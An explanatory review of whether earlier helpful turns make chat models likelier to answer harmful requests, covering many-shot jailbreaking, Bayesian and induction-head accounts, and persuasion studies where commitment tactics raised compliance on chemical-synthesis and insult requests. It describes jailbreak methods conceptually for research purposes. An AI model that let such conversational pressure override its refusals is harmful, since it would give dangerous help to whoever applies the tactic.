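# Does earlier cooperation in a conversation make a chat model more likely to answer a harmful request?

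## What is being claimed, and how does a chat model use the earlier conversation?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are AI systems that answer a person's messages in a conversation. Developers train them to refuse some requests, for example for help with building a weapon or harassing someone. Whether a model refuses can depend on the earlier conversation as well as the request, because the model processes both. One hypothesis is that a model becomes more likely to answer a harmful request after it has given several detailed, helpful replies.

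Suppose someone asks a chat model for a bread recipe, then for a summary of an article, then for help with a cover letter, and gets a full answer each time. The fourth message asks for a note meant to humiliate a classmate. The model would have refused if that message had come first. A direct request is one with no conversation before it, and the model's response to it is the baseline for any claim about the conversation's effect.

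The hypothesis is that the model's earlier replies make it more likely to comply later. If the model writes the note after the three earlier answers, that alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the conversation also made the model's input longer. A different conversation might also have changed what the note seemed to be for, or given the user several tries at getting it.

### One text, reread for every reply

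A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how software called a chat template formats a conversation for this process. The template gives each message a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, or "assistant" for the model. It puts special markers around each message and joins the messages into a single sequence, which ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it produces an end marker, and the user sees the result as a reply.

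Each message from the user or the model is one turn. When the user writes again, the software adds the model's last reply and the new message to the sequence, and the model reads the whole sequence before replying. Everything the model reads before it replies is its context, including its own earlier replies. The model has no other memory of the conversation. Its weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts and that determine how input becomes output, do not change during the conversation.

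Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface to Claude is stateless by default, so a programmer's software sends the full conversation history with each request. (An optional beta feature lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation for a short time instead.) The programmer can also write earlier assistant messages that Claude never produced, and these carry the same "assistant" label as real ones. Researchers use this to test whether changing one earlier reply, with everything else kept the same, changes the next reply.

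Sending the model the full conversation history is a design choice. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with four alternatives that show the model less of its own earlier replies: the latest exchange only, the user's messages with a placeholder for each reply, the user's messages with a one-sentence summary of each reply, and the current message alone.

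Text in the context can also change a model's behaviour in much the way that training would. For example, a model given three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word will probably supply the French without any instruction. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from patterns in the context, with no change to the weights. A question and answer placed in the context to show how the assistant behaves is called a demonstration. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) connects in-context learning to refusal. The technique it describes fills one prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, so that continuing the pattern means answering the next one. Such long dialogues became possible only recently. At the start of 2023 a model could take in about 4,000 tokens, the length of a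 long essay; by April 2024 some could take in a million or more.

### Refusal and its measurement

Compliance here means giving the substance of what the user asked for, and refusal means declining to give it. Some replies fall between the two, such as a vague paragraph that neither declines nor helps. Researchers classify these replies differently. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, count every reply that is not a refusal as compliance. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, separately score refusals and how much of the harmful task the model completed.

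Models learn to refuse during training, which runs in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This gives it language and knowledge, but it doesn't yet reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that if asked for the capital of France, it might continue with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies, and preference optimisation trains it to favour higher-rated replies over lower-rated ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reinforcement learning as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. The last two methods overlap, since one common way to optimise for preferences is to turn human ratings into the reward.

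Developers and outside researchers test whether the refusals hold by red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. In multi-turn red-teaming, they search through a conversation of several turns. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge decides that the model gave the harmful content. The judge may be a person but is often another model.

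*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how judges' mistakes can distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes the judge recognises, and f the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes. The expected attack success rate is then tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the true compliance rate is 10% both for direct requests and for requests at the end of a conversation, and that the judge recognises 90% of real successes in both cases. It wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes after direct requests, but 15% at the end of a conversation, where replies are perhaps longer and harder to assess. The reported rates are then 13.5% and 22.5%, so the conversation appears to raise compliance by nine points even though it has no effect.

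### Five explanations for a late "yes"

If the judge is sound and the late request really does succeed more often, one possible explanation is the general cooperation hypothesis. It holds that any earlier helpful reply, even a harmless one like the bread recipe, makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests later. The model would learn a broad rule from the context, roughly "this assistant does what the user asks", and apply it to the note.

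Dai and Patel express the strictest form of this as a formula. The probability of compliance is f(N_b + N_h), where N_b is the number of harmless demonstrations in the context and N_h is the number of harmful ones. Only the total matters, so exchanging a harmful demonstration for a harmless one doesn't change the probability. They also describe a looser form, amplification, in which harmful demonstrations may have a larger effect but harmless ones also raise the probability of compliance. Experimental results conflict on whether harmless replies raise it at all.

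According to the precedent hypothesis, only earlier compliance with similar or harmful requests makes the model more likely to answer a harmful one. The recipe would make no difference, but a milder insult the model had already written about the same classmate would. The reasoning is that a model answers harmless questions anyway, so one more such answer carries no information about how this assistant treats harmful requests, while an answer to a harmful request does. The probability of compliance is then f(N_h), a function of the number of harmful demonstrations alone, so adding harmless demonstrations does not change it, and raising the harmful share of a fixed total increases it.

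Harmless exchanges might instead make the model less likely to answer a later harmful request, because they strengthen the picture of an assistant that is both helpful and harmless. Dai and Patel call this possibility dilution.

Earlier content can also make the request look innocent. If the conversation had been about a school play on bullying, the cruel note would read as a line of dialogue. The model could then write it without having become more obliging, because it is responding to what looks like a different request. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers a version of this explanation based on the model's internal states, in which a gradual conversation leads the model to represent its own output as less harmful than it would after a single direct request. This explanation raises a scoring problem that the others mostly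 avoid, because sometimes the play is real and writing the line is the right response.

Length alone is another possible explanation, since a long context might weaken refusal whatever it contains. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models may get worse at ordinary tasks in long contexts because training concentrates on short sequences, so very long inputs are unlike those the model was trained on. They do not offer this as an explanation for refusal, where they point to differences in models' safety mechanisms and training. Refusal is also trained, so it might suffer in the same way, but a model given unfamiliar input might just as well refuse more.

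To isolate the effect of context length, Hadeliya and colleagues give AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) both benign and harmful tasks, and pad the context with up to 200,000 tokens of other material. The padding is random tokens, unrelated fiction, encyclopedia articles on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks, and they place it either before or after the task. Padding before the task more closely resembles a conversation, where the earlier turns come before the request.

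The effect of extra attempts is easy to overlook. Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request once and answer the identical request the next time. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success in twenty tries is 64%. Chouldechova and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries.

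A user who asks for the note, meets a refusal, rewords the request and asks again has made several attempts, and so has a tester who restarts every conversation that fails. Set against a direct request that got a single try, such a conversation will look powerful even if its content did nothing. (Within one conversation the formula is only approximate, since each refusal joins the context and may affect the next try.)

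### Predictions that separate the explanations

Researchers can test these explanations against each other by editing the conversation history in four ways. They can replace the earlier exchanges with harmless ones of about the same length on unrelated subjects. They can put the original exchanges into a single message, as a quoted dialogue with the request at the end. They can keep the user's messages but replace the model's replies with filler of equal length. Or they can remove the earlier conversation and send only the request.

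The table gives the prediction for each explanation taken alone. The predictions are for edited versions of a conversation that produces more compliance than a single direct request, and they assume that every edited version gets as many tries as the original. "Stays" means that the extra compliance remains after the edit.

| Explanation | Made harmless | Moved into one message | Replies replaced by filler | Removed |
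|---|---|---|---|---|
| General cooperation | Stays | Stays, unless speaker labels matter | Disappears | Disappears |
| Precedent | Disappears | Stays, unless speaker labels matter | Disappears | Disappears |
| Request looks innocent | Disappears | Stays | Shrinks or stays | Disappears |
| Sheer length | Stays | Stays | Stays | Disappears |
| Extra attempts | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Replacing the earlier harmful exchanges with harmless ones separates general cooperation from precedent. It can't separate general cooperation from length, because the harmless conversation is just as long, but replacing the exchanges with filler can. Only removing the history can reveal the effect of extra attempts, and only if the direct request gets as many tries as the conversation had. If a tester removes the history and also cuts the tries to one, compliance will fall under all five explanations,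 so the result will do little to distinguish them.

The single-message edit, which puts the earlier dialogue inside the user's message, helps show whether a model responds to any written record of an assistant complying or only to turns labeled as the assistant's. If any record is enough, the quoted dialogue should work about as well as real turns, and many-shot jailbreaking relies on something like this. The effect should be weaker if the label matters.

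Testing whether the earlier conversation makes a harmful request look innocent requires an extra condition, because harmless material on a related subject could have that effect by itself. A warm-up about the school play therefore tests something different from a warm-up about bread, though both are harmless. Replacing the model's replies with filler is also an incomplete test, since the user's own messages may have made the request look innocent.

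Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, provide a clean template for the filler edit, though they apply it to ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding, not to harmful requests. They take finished conversations, replay the user's messages exactly, and replace each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In a second version, they repeat the word until it matches the length of the original reply. Any difference in results between the two versions comes from length, and any effect they share comes from losing the content of the replies. Because the user's messages stay the same, the method leaves out how a real person would have reacted to the changed replies.

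They also compare giving a task in one message with revealing it piece by piece. This is a less controlled test than moving a quoted dialogue into one message, because the single-message version removes the model's intermediate replies as well as the separate turns.

Neutral filler may not be neutral when the requests are harmful. "Acknowledged" after a request for something cruel can read as agreement, and the placeholder that Huang and colleagues use, which states that a response was provided, is even closer to a record of compliance. Either could leave a slight precedent in a context meant to contain none, so an effect that persists with filler is not necessarily caused by length. A real conversation may also be long, contain a mild precedent and reframe the request all at once. In that case, editing the conversation should reduce the effect without eliminating it.

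## How can an earlier reply change the next one?

An earlier reply can affect the next one only through the text it leaves in the context. Researchers have looked for the parts of models that pick up patterns from that text. They have also described the process more abstractly, as an inference about what sort of assistant is speaking or as a brief form of training. These descriptions overlap, and much of the evidence for them comes from tasks unrelated to harmful requests.

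### Copying a pattern

Nearly all chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Most layers contain attention heads. For every token, an attention head assigns weights to earlier tokens and brings in information from those with high weights.

Some of these heads copy tokens from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head makes B more likely.

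Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later repeats "Ada". A head in an early layer has already marked each token with the one before it, so "Quill" is marked as following "Ada". The induction head, in a later layer, finds that mark and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

In a conversation, this kind of copying could carry over the way replies begin. If the assistant's last three replies all opened with "Sure", the word has followed the assistant marker three times, and copying makes it more likely to follow again. A reply that opens with "Sure" will probably go on to comply. The earlier replies could have been about a harmless topic such as bread, so literal copying would support the general cooperation hypothesis.

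Olsson and colleagues also propose a looser kind of copying, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones. A model that copies this way would answer a question much as it answered a similar one earlier. This favours the precedent hypothesis, since a request to humiliate a classmate resembles a request for a milder insult much more than it resembles a request for a recipe.

The evidence that induction heads help models use earlier text is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed at the same time as the models suddenly got better at using earlier text, and changes to the architecture that shifted one also shifted the other. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

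*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test in newer models. With every induction head disabled, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model still beat chance but did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

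Induction heads help predict the next token of a repetitive sequence, but other heads seem to matter more for picking up a task from examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes a whole task, such as "translate into French". To find function-vector heads, they took prompts with ten examples of a task and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this made the right answer more likely, that head was carrying information about the task.

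Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads generally hurt their ability to learn tasks from examples more than disabling induction heads did, and the gap grew with model size. Some heads act as both types, which had confounded earlier results. When the researchers left the strongest function-vector heads active, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little damage as disabling heads at random.

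Induction heads still mattered more on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three other models.

So a model that has read several questions and answers probably carries forward a kind of summary of what the answers have in common, as well as a tendency to repeat their wording. The summary could be "answer the question", as general cooperation implies, or "answer even harmful questions", as precedent implies. These experiments can't show which, because they used token sequences and ordinary language tasks and did not measure refusal.

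### Inferring what kind of assistant is speaking

Another approach considers what a good predictor of text would do, rather than how the model works internally. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) note that the sentences of a document usually share a hidden property, which they call a latent concept. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out from the earlier sentences what kind of document it is. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it can infer that the text is listing nationalities and continue with "Polish".

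For a finite set of concepts c, the prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt),

where the sum runs over the concepts. The model makes a prediction under each concept and weights it by how probable that concept is, given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, each new example shifts weight towards the concepts that made the example likely.

Xie and colleagues proved that a model's predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the prompt's unnatural format obscures. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, and that a simple statistical process (a mixture of hidden Markov models) generated that text. They also trained small models on artificial text of this kind, and the models learned from examples in the prompt. Real text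 is much messier, so the proof shows how in-context learning could arise, but not that it arises this way in chat models.

The idea applies to refusal if we treat the kind of assistant in the dialogue as the concept. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and later training makes a careful assistant by far the most likely. Each earlier reply is then evidence about which kind of assistant this is.

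An example with invented figures illustrates the reasoning. Suppose there are only two kinds of assistant. One answers anything and complies with a harmful request with probability 0.9, while the other refuses harm and complies with probability 0.01. At the start, the odds are 1 to 999 that the assistant is the kind that answers anything. The chance that it complies with a direct harmful request is therefore 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1%.

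If the context also includes one answer to a harmful request, the odds that the assistant answers anything rise to 90 to 999, because such an assistant is 90 times as likely to have given that answer (0.9 divided by 0.01). The chance of compliance with the next harmful request rises to about 8%. A second such answer multiplies the odds by 90 again and raises the chance to about 80%.

| Earlier replies in the context | Odds that the assistant answers anything | Chance of compliance with the next harmful request |
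|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 1.1% |
| One harmful answer | 90 to 999 | 8.4% |
| Two harmful answers | 8,100 to 999 | 80% |
| One harmful answer and one refusal | 9 to 999 | 1.8% |
| 100 harmless answers, equally likely from both kinds | 1 to 999 | 1.1% |
| 100 harmless answers, slightly likelier from the kind that answers anything | 62 to 999 | 6.2% |

Any number of harmless answers changes nothing if both kinds of assistant would give them equally often. This is the precedent hypothesis. But an assistant that refuses harmful requests may also refuse a few harmless ones. Suppose it answers harmless questions with probability 0.95, and the assistant that answers anything does so with probability 0.99. Each harmless answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant answers anything by about 1.04, and a hundred of them multiply the odds by about 62. This raises the probability from 0.1%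 to nearly 6%, which is still a smaller shift than a single harmful answer would cause.

The inference account is therefore compatible with both hypotheses, and the choice between them depends on how much harmless answers reveal about the assistant. The account also suggests that answering a harmless question should matter most when an overcautious assistant might have refused. For example, explaining how to kill a frozen computer program would be better evidence than giving a bread recipe, which practically every assistant would do.

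In this example, someone placed the earlier answers in the context. If the model writes its own replies instead, the same arithmetic implies that, averaged over all conversations, it is exactly as likely to answer the second harmful request as the first. It answers the first about 1% of the time, and its chance of answering the second is then about 8%. The other 99% of the time it refuses, which makes it slightly less likely to answer the second.

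For a strictly Bayesian model, one "yes" makes another more likely, but the model's own replies do not raise its average compliance. They appear to raise it if a tester drops the conversations that begin with a refusal and continues the others, which is a form of the extra-attempts problem.

Statisticians call this balance the martingale property. On average, a Bayesian learner's own outputs don't move its predictions in any particular direction. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested for the property by having models extend a dataset themselves. The property held over short runs, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. Real models might therefore shift towards or away from compliance just as their own output accumulates, although the test did not involve refusal.

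### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-known measurements of how demonstrations affect refusal come from Anthropic's 2024 work on many-shot jailbreaking. The models tested are now several generations old, so the attack's success rates are mainly of historical interest, but theories of the effect still have to explain how those rates changed with the number of demonstrations.

The invented dialogues contained up to several hundred exchanges, and the model under test had written none of the answers. The technique failed on Claude 2.0 with five exchanges but worked consistently with 256. Anthropic also tried the technique on five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, using yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. About 128 exchanges were enough to make all five answer in line with the trait.

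The effect followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, n:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the harmful reply, and E is the average over test questions. A smaller value on the left means the harmful reply is more likely. C sets the starting level, α determines how quickly the model learns from the demonstrations, and K is the level the curve approaches as n grows.

A power law of this kind can make a technique look useless when it is tested with only a few demonstrations. With invented values of C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the typical probability of the harmful reply is 0.005% after one demonstration, 0.7% after four, 8% after 16 and 54% after 256. A tester who stopped at four would probably have seen only refusals, even though the probability was already rising according to the same power law.

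P is also the probability of one particular reply, word for word. When the reply is long, demonstrations can raise P by making its style and format easier to predict, even if the model is no more willing to help. This matters much less for the yes-or-no questions, where the reply is one word. Anthropic also counted harmful replies directly, and these increased with the number of demonstrations.

The same type of curve fitted results on six harmless datasets of questions on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. Anthropic ran these tests on the base model for Claude 2.0. It took the match as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on ordinary in-context learning, in which case the weakness might be hard to remove without damaging that useful ability.

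The match is only suggestive, because different mechanisms can produce similar curves. Anthropic derived a power law from a toy model in which one attention head averages information from all the demonstrations, but left testing whether real models do this to later work.

The subject of the demonstrations also mattered. Demonstrations about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 more likely to answer questions about deception, but a mixture from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations about deception itself. Earlier answers can therefore affect the reply to a request on a different subject. These results make sense if the model is inferring what kind of assistant is speaking, because answers on one narrow subject could come from an assistant that fails to refuse only on that subject.

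Anthropic also varied the speaker labels, for instance by swapping "user" and "assistant". This moved the curve up or down but hardly changed its slope. When the labels were unrelated words, the model's internal representations of them gradually came to resemble those of the real labels. The model evidently inferred from the dialogue which speaker was the assistant, so demonstrations can work without genuine assistant turns.

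### How well the inference account fits

A good fit to such curves is weak evidence for any one theory. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a curve from Bayes' rule and compared it with a power law and two other formulas. On seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, each of the four formulas had an average error between 16% and 17%. Arora and colleagues conclude that Bayesian learning is compatible with models' behavior, but do not claim to have proved that models are Bayesian.

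Their formula separates how likely a behaviour is at the start from how quickly demonstrations bring it out. They used it to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained as a chat model. The training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start, but enough demonstrations still brought it back.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, ran a more demanding test, because they manipulated the starting odds and the evidence separately. They changed the evidence by adding up to 128 demonstrations. To change the starting odds they used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations and so pushes it towards some trait. If the model combines the two in a Bayesian way, their effects should add up on the scale of log odds:

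log odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting tendency, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of demonstrations. The other letters are constants that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to the data. Without steering, the formula is the logarithm of the calculation in the worked example, except that the evidence may grow more slowly than N.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. The model saw demonstrations that answered as the persona would, then read a statement and said whether it would say such a thing. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths that weren't used to fit it. The formula also predicted roughly how many demonstrations would make the persona dominant. As demonstrations were added, the model's behaviour followed an S-shaped curve. It changed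 little at first, then switched rapidly and levelled off, much like the jump from 8% to 80% in the worked example.

This is the best evidence that something like the inference account describes a real model, but agreeing with a callous statement is different from complying with a harmful request. The formula also describes average behaviour and allows for only two concepts. In some other models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

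The exponent 1 − α in the formula means that each further demonstration adds less evidence than the one before. The worked example instead treats every answer as independent, so it exaggerates the effect of long runs. If α were 0.5, 100 harmless answers would count as only ten. They would raise the odds about 1.5-fold instead of 62-fold, and the chance of compliance would stay close to 1%.

Models also depart from Bayes' rule by giving older evidence less weight. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, gave six small models sequences of 100 die rolls or other random numbers whose source changed halfway through. The models' predictions looked roughly Bayesian, except that older evidence lost some of its weight at every step. The chat versions of the models discounted older evidence more than the base versions did.

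If older replies lost their influence on refusal in the same way, a bread recipe from fifty turns ago would have almost no effect, and the effect of a long run of harmless answers would be limited. But the formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted also gradually reduces the influence of the starting odds. Applied literally, it would move a cautious assistant closer to even odds of refusing a harmful request during any long conversation, whatever the subject, which would look like an effect of length alone. The experiment used dice, which involve nothing like a trained reluctance to do harm, so it can't show whether such a reluctance fades.

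*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) adds that models' updates match Bayes' rule less closely as an interaction goes on. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally break the rule when they state their updated beliefs as probabilities, although reasoning and the ability to run code greatly improve their performance. But a model could be bad at stating correct probabilities and still respond to its context in a roughly Bayesian way.

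### Demonstrations as temporary training

Another possible explanation is that demonstrations act like training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example changes the weights slightly and makes similar answers more likely. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful demonstrations have a similar effect while they are in the context, even though the stored weights stay the same.

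The researchers first placed one harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations and recorded the model's internal activations at the final token. They compared these with the activations for ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. In both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the question's activations started among those of the harmful prompts and moved steadily towards those of the harmless ones. After 16 demonstrations, they were entirely on the harmless side. Because each added demonstration also made the context longer, the measurement does not separate the effect of content from that of length.

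The comparison with training is an interpretation of this drift. Chen and colleagues write the activation after N demonstrations as if the model had taken one small training step on them. They then keep only the first-order term, which is accurate only for small steps:

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z·∇L

ΔZ is the shift in the activation, and η is the step size. Each term in the sum combines the gradients of the activation and of the training error on one demonstration, both taken with respect to the weights.

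This formula averages over the demonstrations, so sixteen similar ones would move the activation about as far as one, unless η grows with their number. The formula can suggest why the activation moves in a particular direction. Without a further assumption, it doesn't explain why more demonstrations move it further, which is the main question about many-shot jailbreaking.

More demonstrations also did not always produce more compliance in these tests. The attack success rate on the Llama model peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations, although the tests used up to 256. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 became more compliant as demonstrations were added, but their attack success rates reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256.

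The drift towards harmless prompts also fits the explanation that earlier content makes a request look innocent. An assistant that recognised the harm and complied anyway might show a different pattern.

The training and inference accounts may describe the same process at different levels. In both, demonstrations push the model in a particular direction. Bigelow and colleagues likewise treat the change as the model's internal state moving towards a new concept.

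### Is there a separate "consistency pressure"?

A model that predicts how a dialogue continues will usually make the assistant behave as it did before, just as it would keep a character in a novel recognisable. Copying the pattern of earlier replies and inferring what kind of speaker wrote them both produce this consistency. People who have agreed to a small favour are often more willing to agree to a larger one, partly because they want to seem consistent. A chat model that has already helped might be under similar pressure, but it could behave consistently without it.

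An earlier reply has the same effect on the next one whether the model wrote it or a programmer inserted it, so the effect can't come from a memory of having agreed.

"Consistency pressure" would add to the explanation if it correctly predicted a result that the other mechanisms do not. Varying the order of earlier replies could test this. In the worked example, a harmful answer and a refusal leave the chance of compliance at 1.8% in either order. If an early commitment has an extra effect on the model, compliance should be higher when the harmful answer comes first.

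*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports an effect of this kind in a task that did not involve refusal, in which models judged whether to convict a defendant as evidence arrived over several rounds. Their updates were close to Bayesian, but they gave too little weight to late, weak evidence that contradicted a position based on earlier, stronger evidence. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested on dice instead gave too little weight to the older evidence, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the task.

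To test this for refusal, researchers could put the same answer and the same refusal in the context in both orders, each followed by the same harmful request. Higher compliance when the answer comes first would be evidence for a separate consistency effect. Without such a result, "consistency pressure" only names behaviour that copying and inference already explain.

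## Does one earlier answer change how the next request is treated?

People tend to grant a larger favour after granting a small one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reports two experiments that tested it. In one, the researchers telephoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about the household products they used. Three days later they called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards. Women who had taken the first call were more than twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the larger request.

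The effect also appeared when different people made the two requests, so loyalty to one caller can't be the whole explanation. Something from the first request presumably stays with the person, perhaps a sense of being someone who helps with such things.

Researchers can run much the same experiment on a model by comparing its response to a direct request with its response to the same request after it has answered an easier one.

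### An easier request first

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment as part of a larger study of persuasion, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They took seven principles of influence from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that did not. The principle of commitment corresponds to the foot in the door, and the others include authority, scarcity and shared identity.

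The models tested were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason in text before answering. Each target request was about how to make one of six regulated chemicals. There were 500 conversations for every combination of model, chemical, principle and type of prompt, or 126,000 in total.

In the commitment condition, the model first answers an easier request of the same kind and then receives the target request. Compliance was 83%, compared with 47% when the target request came alone. This comparison uses 18,000 of the conversations. Commitment produced the largest increase of the seven principles. Averaged over all seven, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

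An earlier, smaller study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), used 28,000 conversations to test whether GPT-4o mini, an older model, would insult the user or explain how to make a restricted substance. The model gave the insult in 19% of conversations when asked directly and in 100% when it had already given a milder one. Across both kinds of request, compliance rose from 10% to 100%.

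Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* presents the weaker effects of 2026 as a sign that newer models are harder to persuade. That may be true, but Meincke and colleagues note that the earlier study used an easier request as well as a smaller model that did not reason before answering. The insult request is also a special case, because a user who asks for a mild insult and then a stronger one appears to be playing a game. The first exchange could make the second request look innocent without making the model more willing to comply in general.

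The models behind the 2026 average differed widely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports the commitment results by model. Compliance rose from 32.7% to 65.8% on GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 15.9 percentage points on Claude Haiku 4.5.

The gain on Haiku 4.5 was small partly because the model already complied with most direct requests. These figures and the pooled rates together imply a rate of about 82%, so it could gain at most 18 percentage points. Its odds of complying rose about tenfold, compared with fourfold for GPT-5 mini and seventeenfold for Gemini 3 Flash. If earlier replies work by shifting the odds, as the inference account suggests, Haiku 4.5 was not especially resistant to them.

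"Compliance" in these figures includes partial answers. Meincke and colleagues graded replies on three levels, and the middle level covers replies that name ingredients but omit details such as quantities. Dolan (2026) writes in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the headline rates count compliance "in some capacity". An unknown share of the increase may therefore be partial answers.

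The grader, GPT-5 mini, was also one of the three models tested, so it scored its own transcripts along with the others. Human raters checked a random sample of 70 conversations, and their scores correlated with the grader's at about 0.73. That leaves room for grading errors, but they would have to be large and mostly in one condition to produce a gap of 36 points.

### What else the first exchange adds

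Meincke and colleagues describe their control prompts as similar to the persuasive ones in length, tone and context. But the control for commitment is only the target request. The treatment therefore adds an earlier exchange, related subject matter, an example of a detailed answer, and an act of compliance, all at once. A conversation that moves from one chemistry question to another could also look more like coursework than the second question alone.

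The study's test of reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour, gives some evidence against subject matter as the main cause. In the published example, both versions of the prompt included notes from the user that answered an easier, related question, so the context contained related material even though the model had not complied with anything. Compliance was 24% with the control version and 31% with the persuasive one, compared with 47% when the target request was sent alone.

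So an earlier answer from the assistant seemed to make the model more likely to answer the request, but related notes from the user did not. The comparison is rough because the notes came in the same message as the request, and unsolicited notes may have made the model more likely to refuse. A better control would have the model answer a harmless question about the same subject before the target request.

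The 2025 study incidentally tests whether a general promise to help has any effect. In its scarcity condition, the user first asked for help without saying what the task was, and the model agreed. The user then asked for an insult. The model complied in 13% of conversations when the user had said there was no time limit, slightly less often than with the direct request. It complied in 85% when the user had allowed only a minute.

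The model had agreed to help in both versions, so its agreement can't explain the difference between them. Agreeing to help is a weaker form of cooperation than helping, but if models tended to stay consistent with their earlier commitments, an explicit offer of help should probably have raised compliance above the rate for a direct request.

Small changes in wording also had large effects in the 2026 study. All seven control prompts asked for the same six things, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point range is slightly larger than the commitment effect, even though none of the control prompts was meant to persuade. An experiment that uses only one wording for the easier request therefore doesn't show how large the effect would be with another wording.

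The wordings were not a random sample either. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models sometimes detect a persuasion tactic, and "compliance rates plummet" when they do, so the researchers had to find subtler versions for these models. The average compliance rate over the seven principles may therefore be higher than an ordinary user would get on a first attempt. This matters less for commitment, which needs no special phrasing.

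### Requests near the boundary

Meincke and colleagues also chose their target requests based on how models responded in a pilot. They tested every candidate and picked one chemical per category from those for which models neither always refused nor always answered. This is a sensible way to look for an effect, because compliance can't rise if models always answer a request. But the increase they found applies to borderline requests, where a given change in the odds of compliance changes the compliance rate most.

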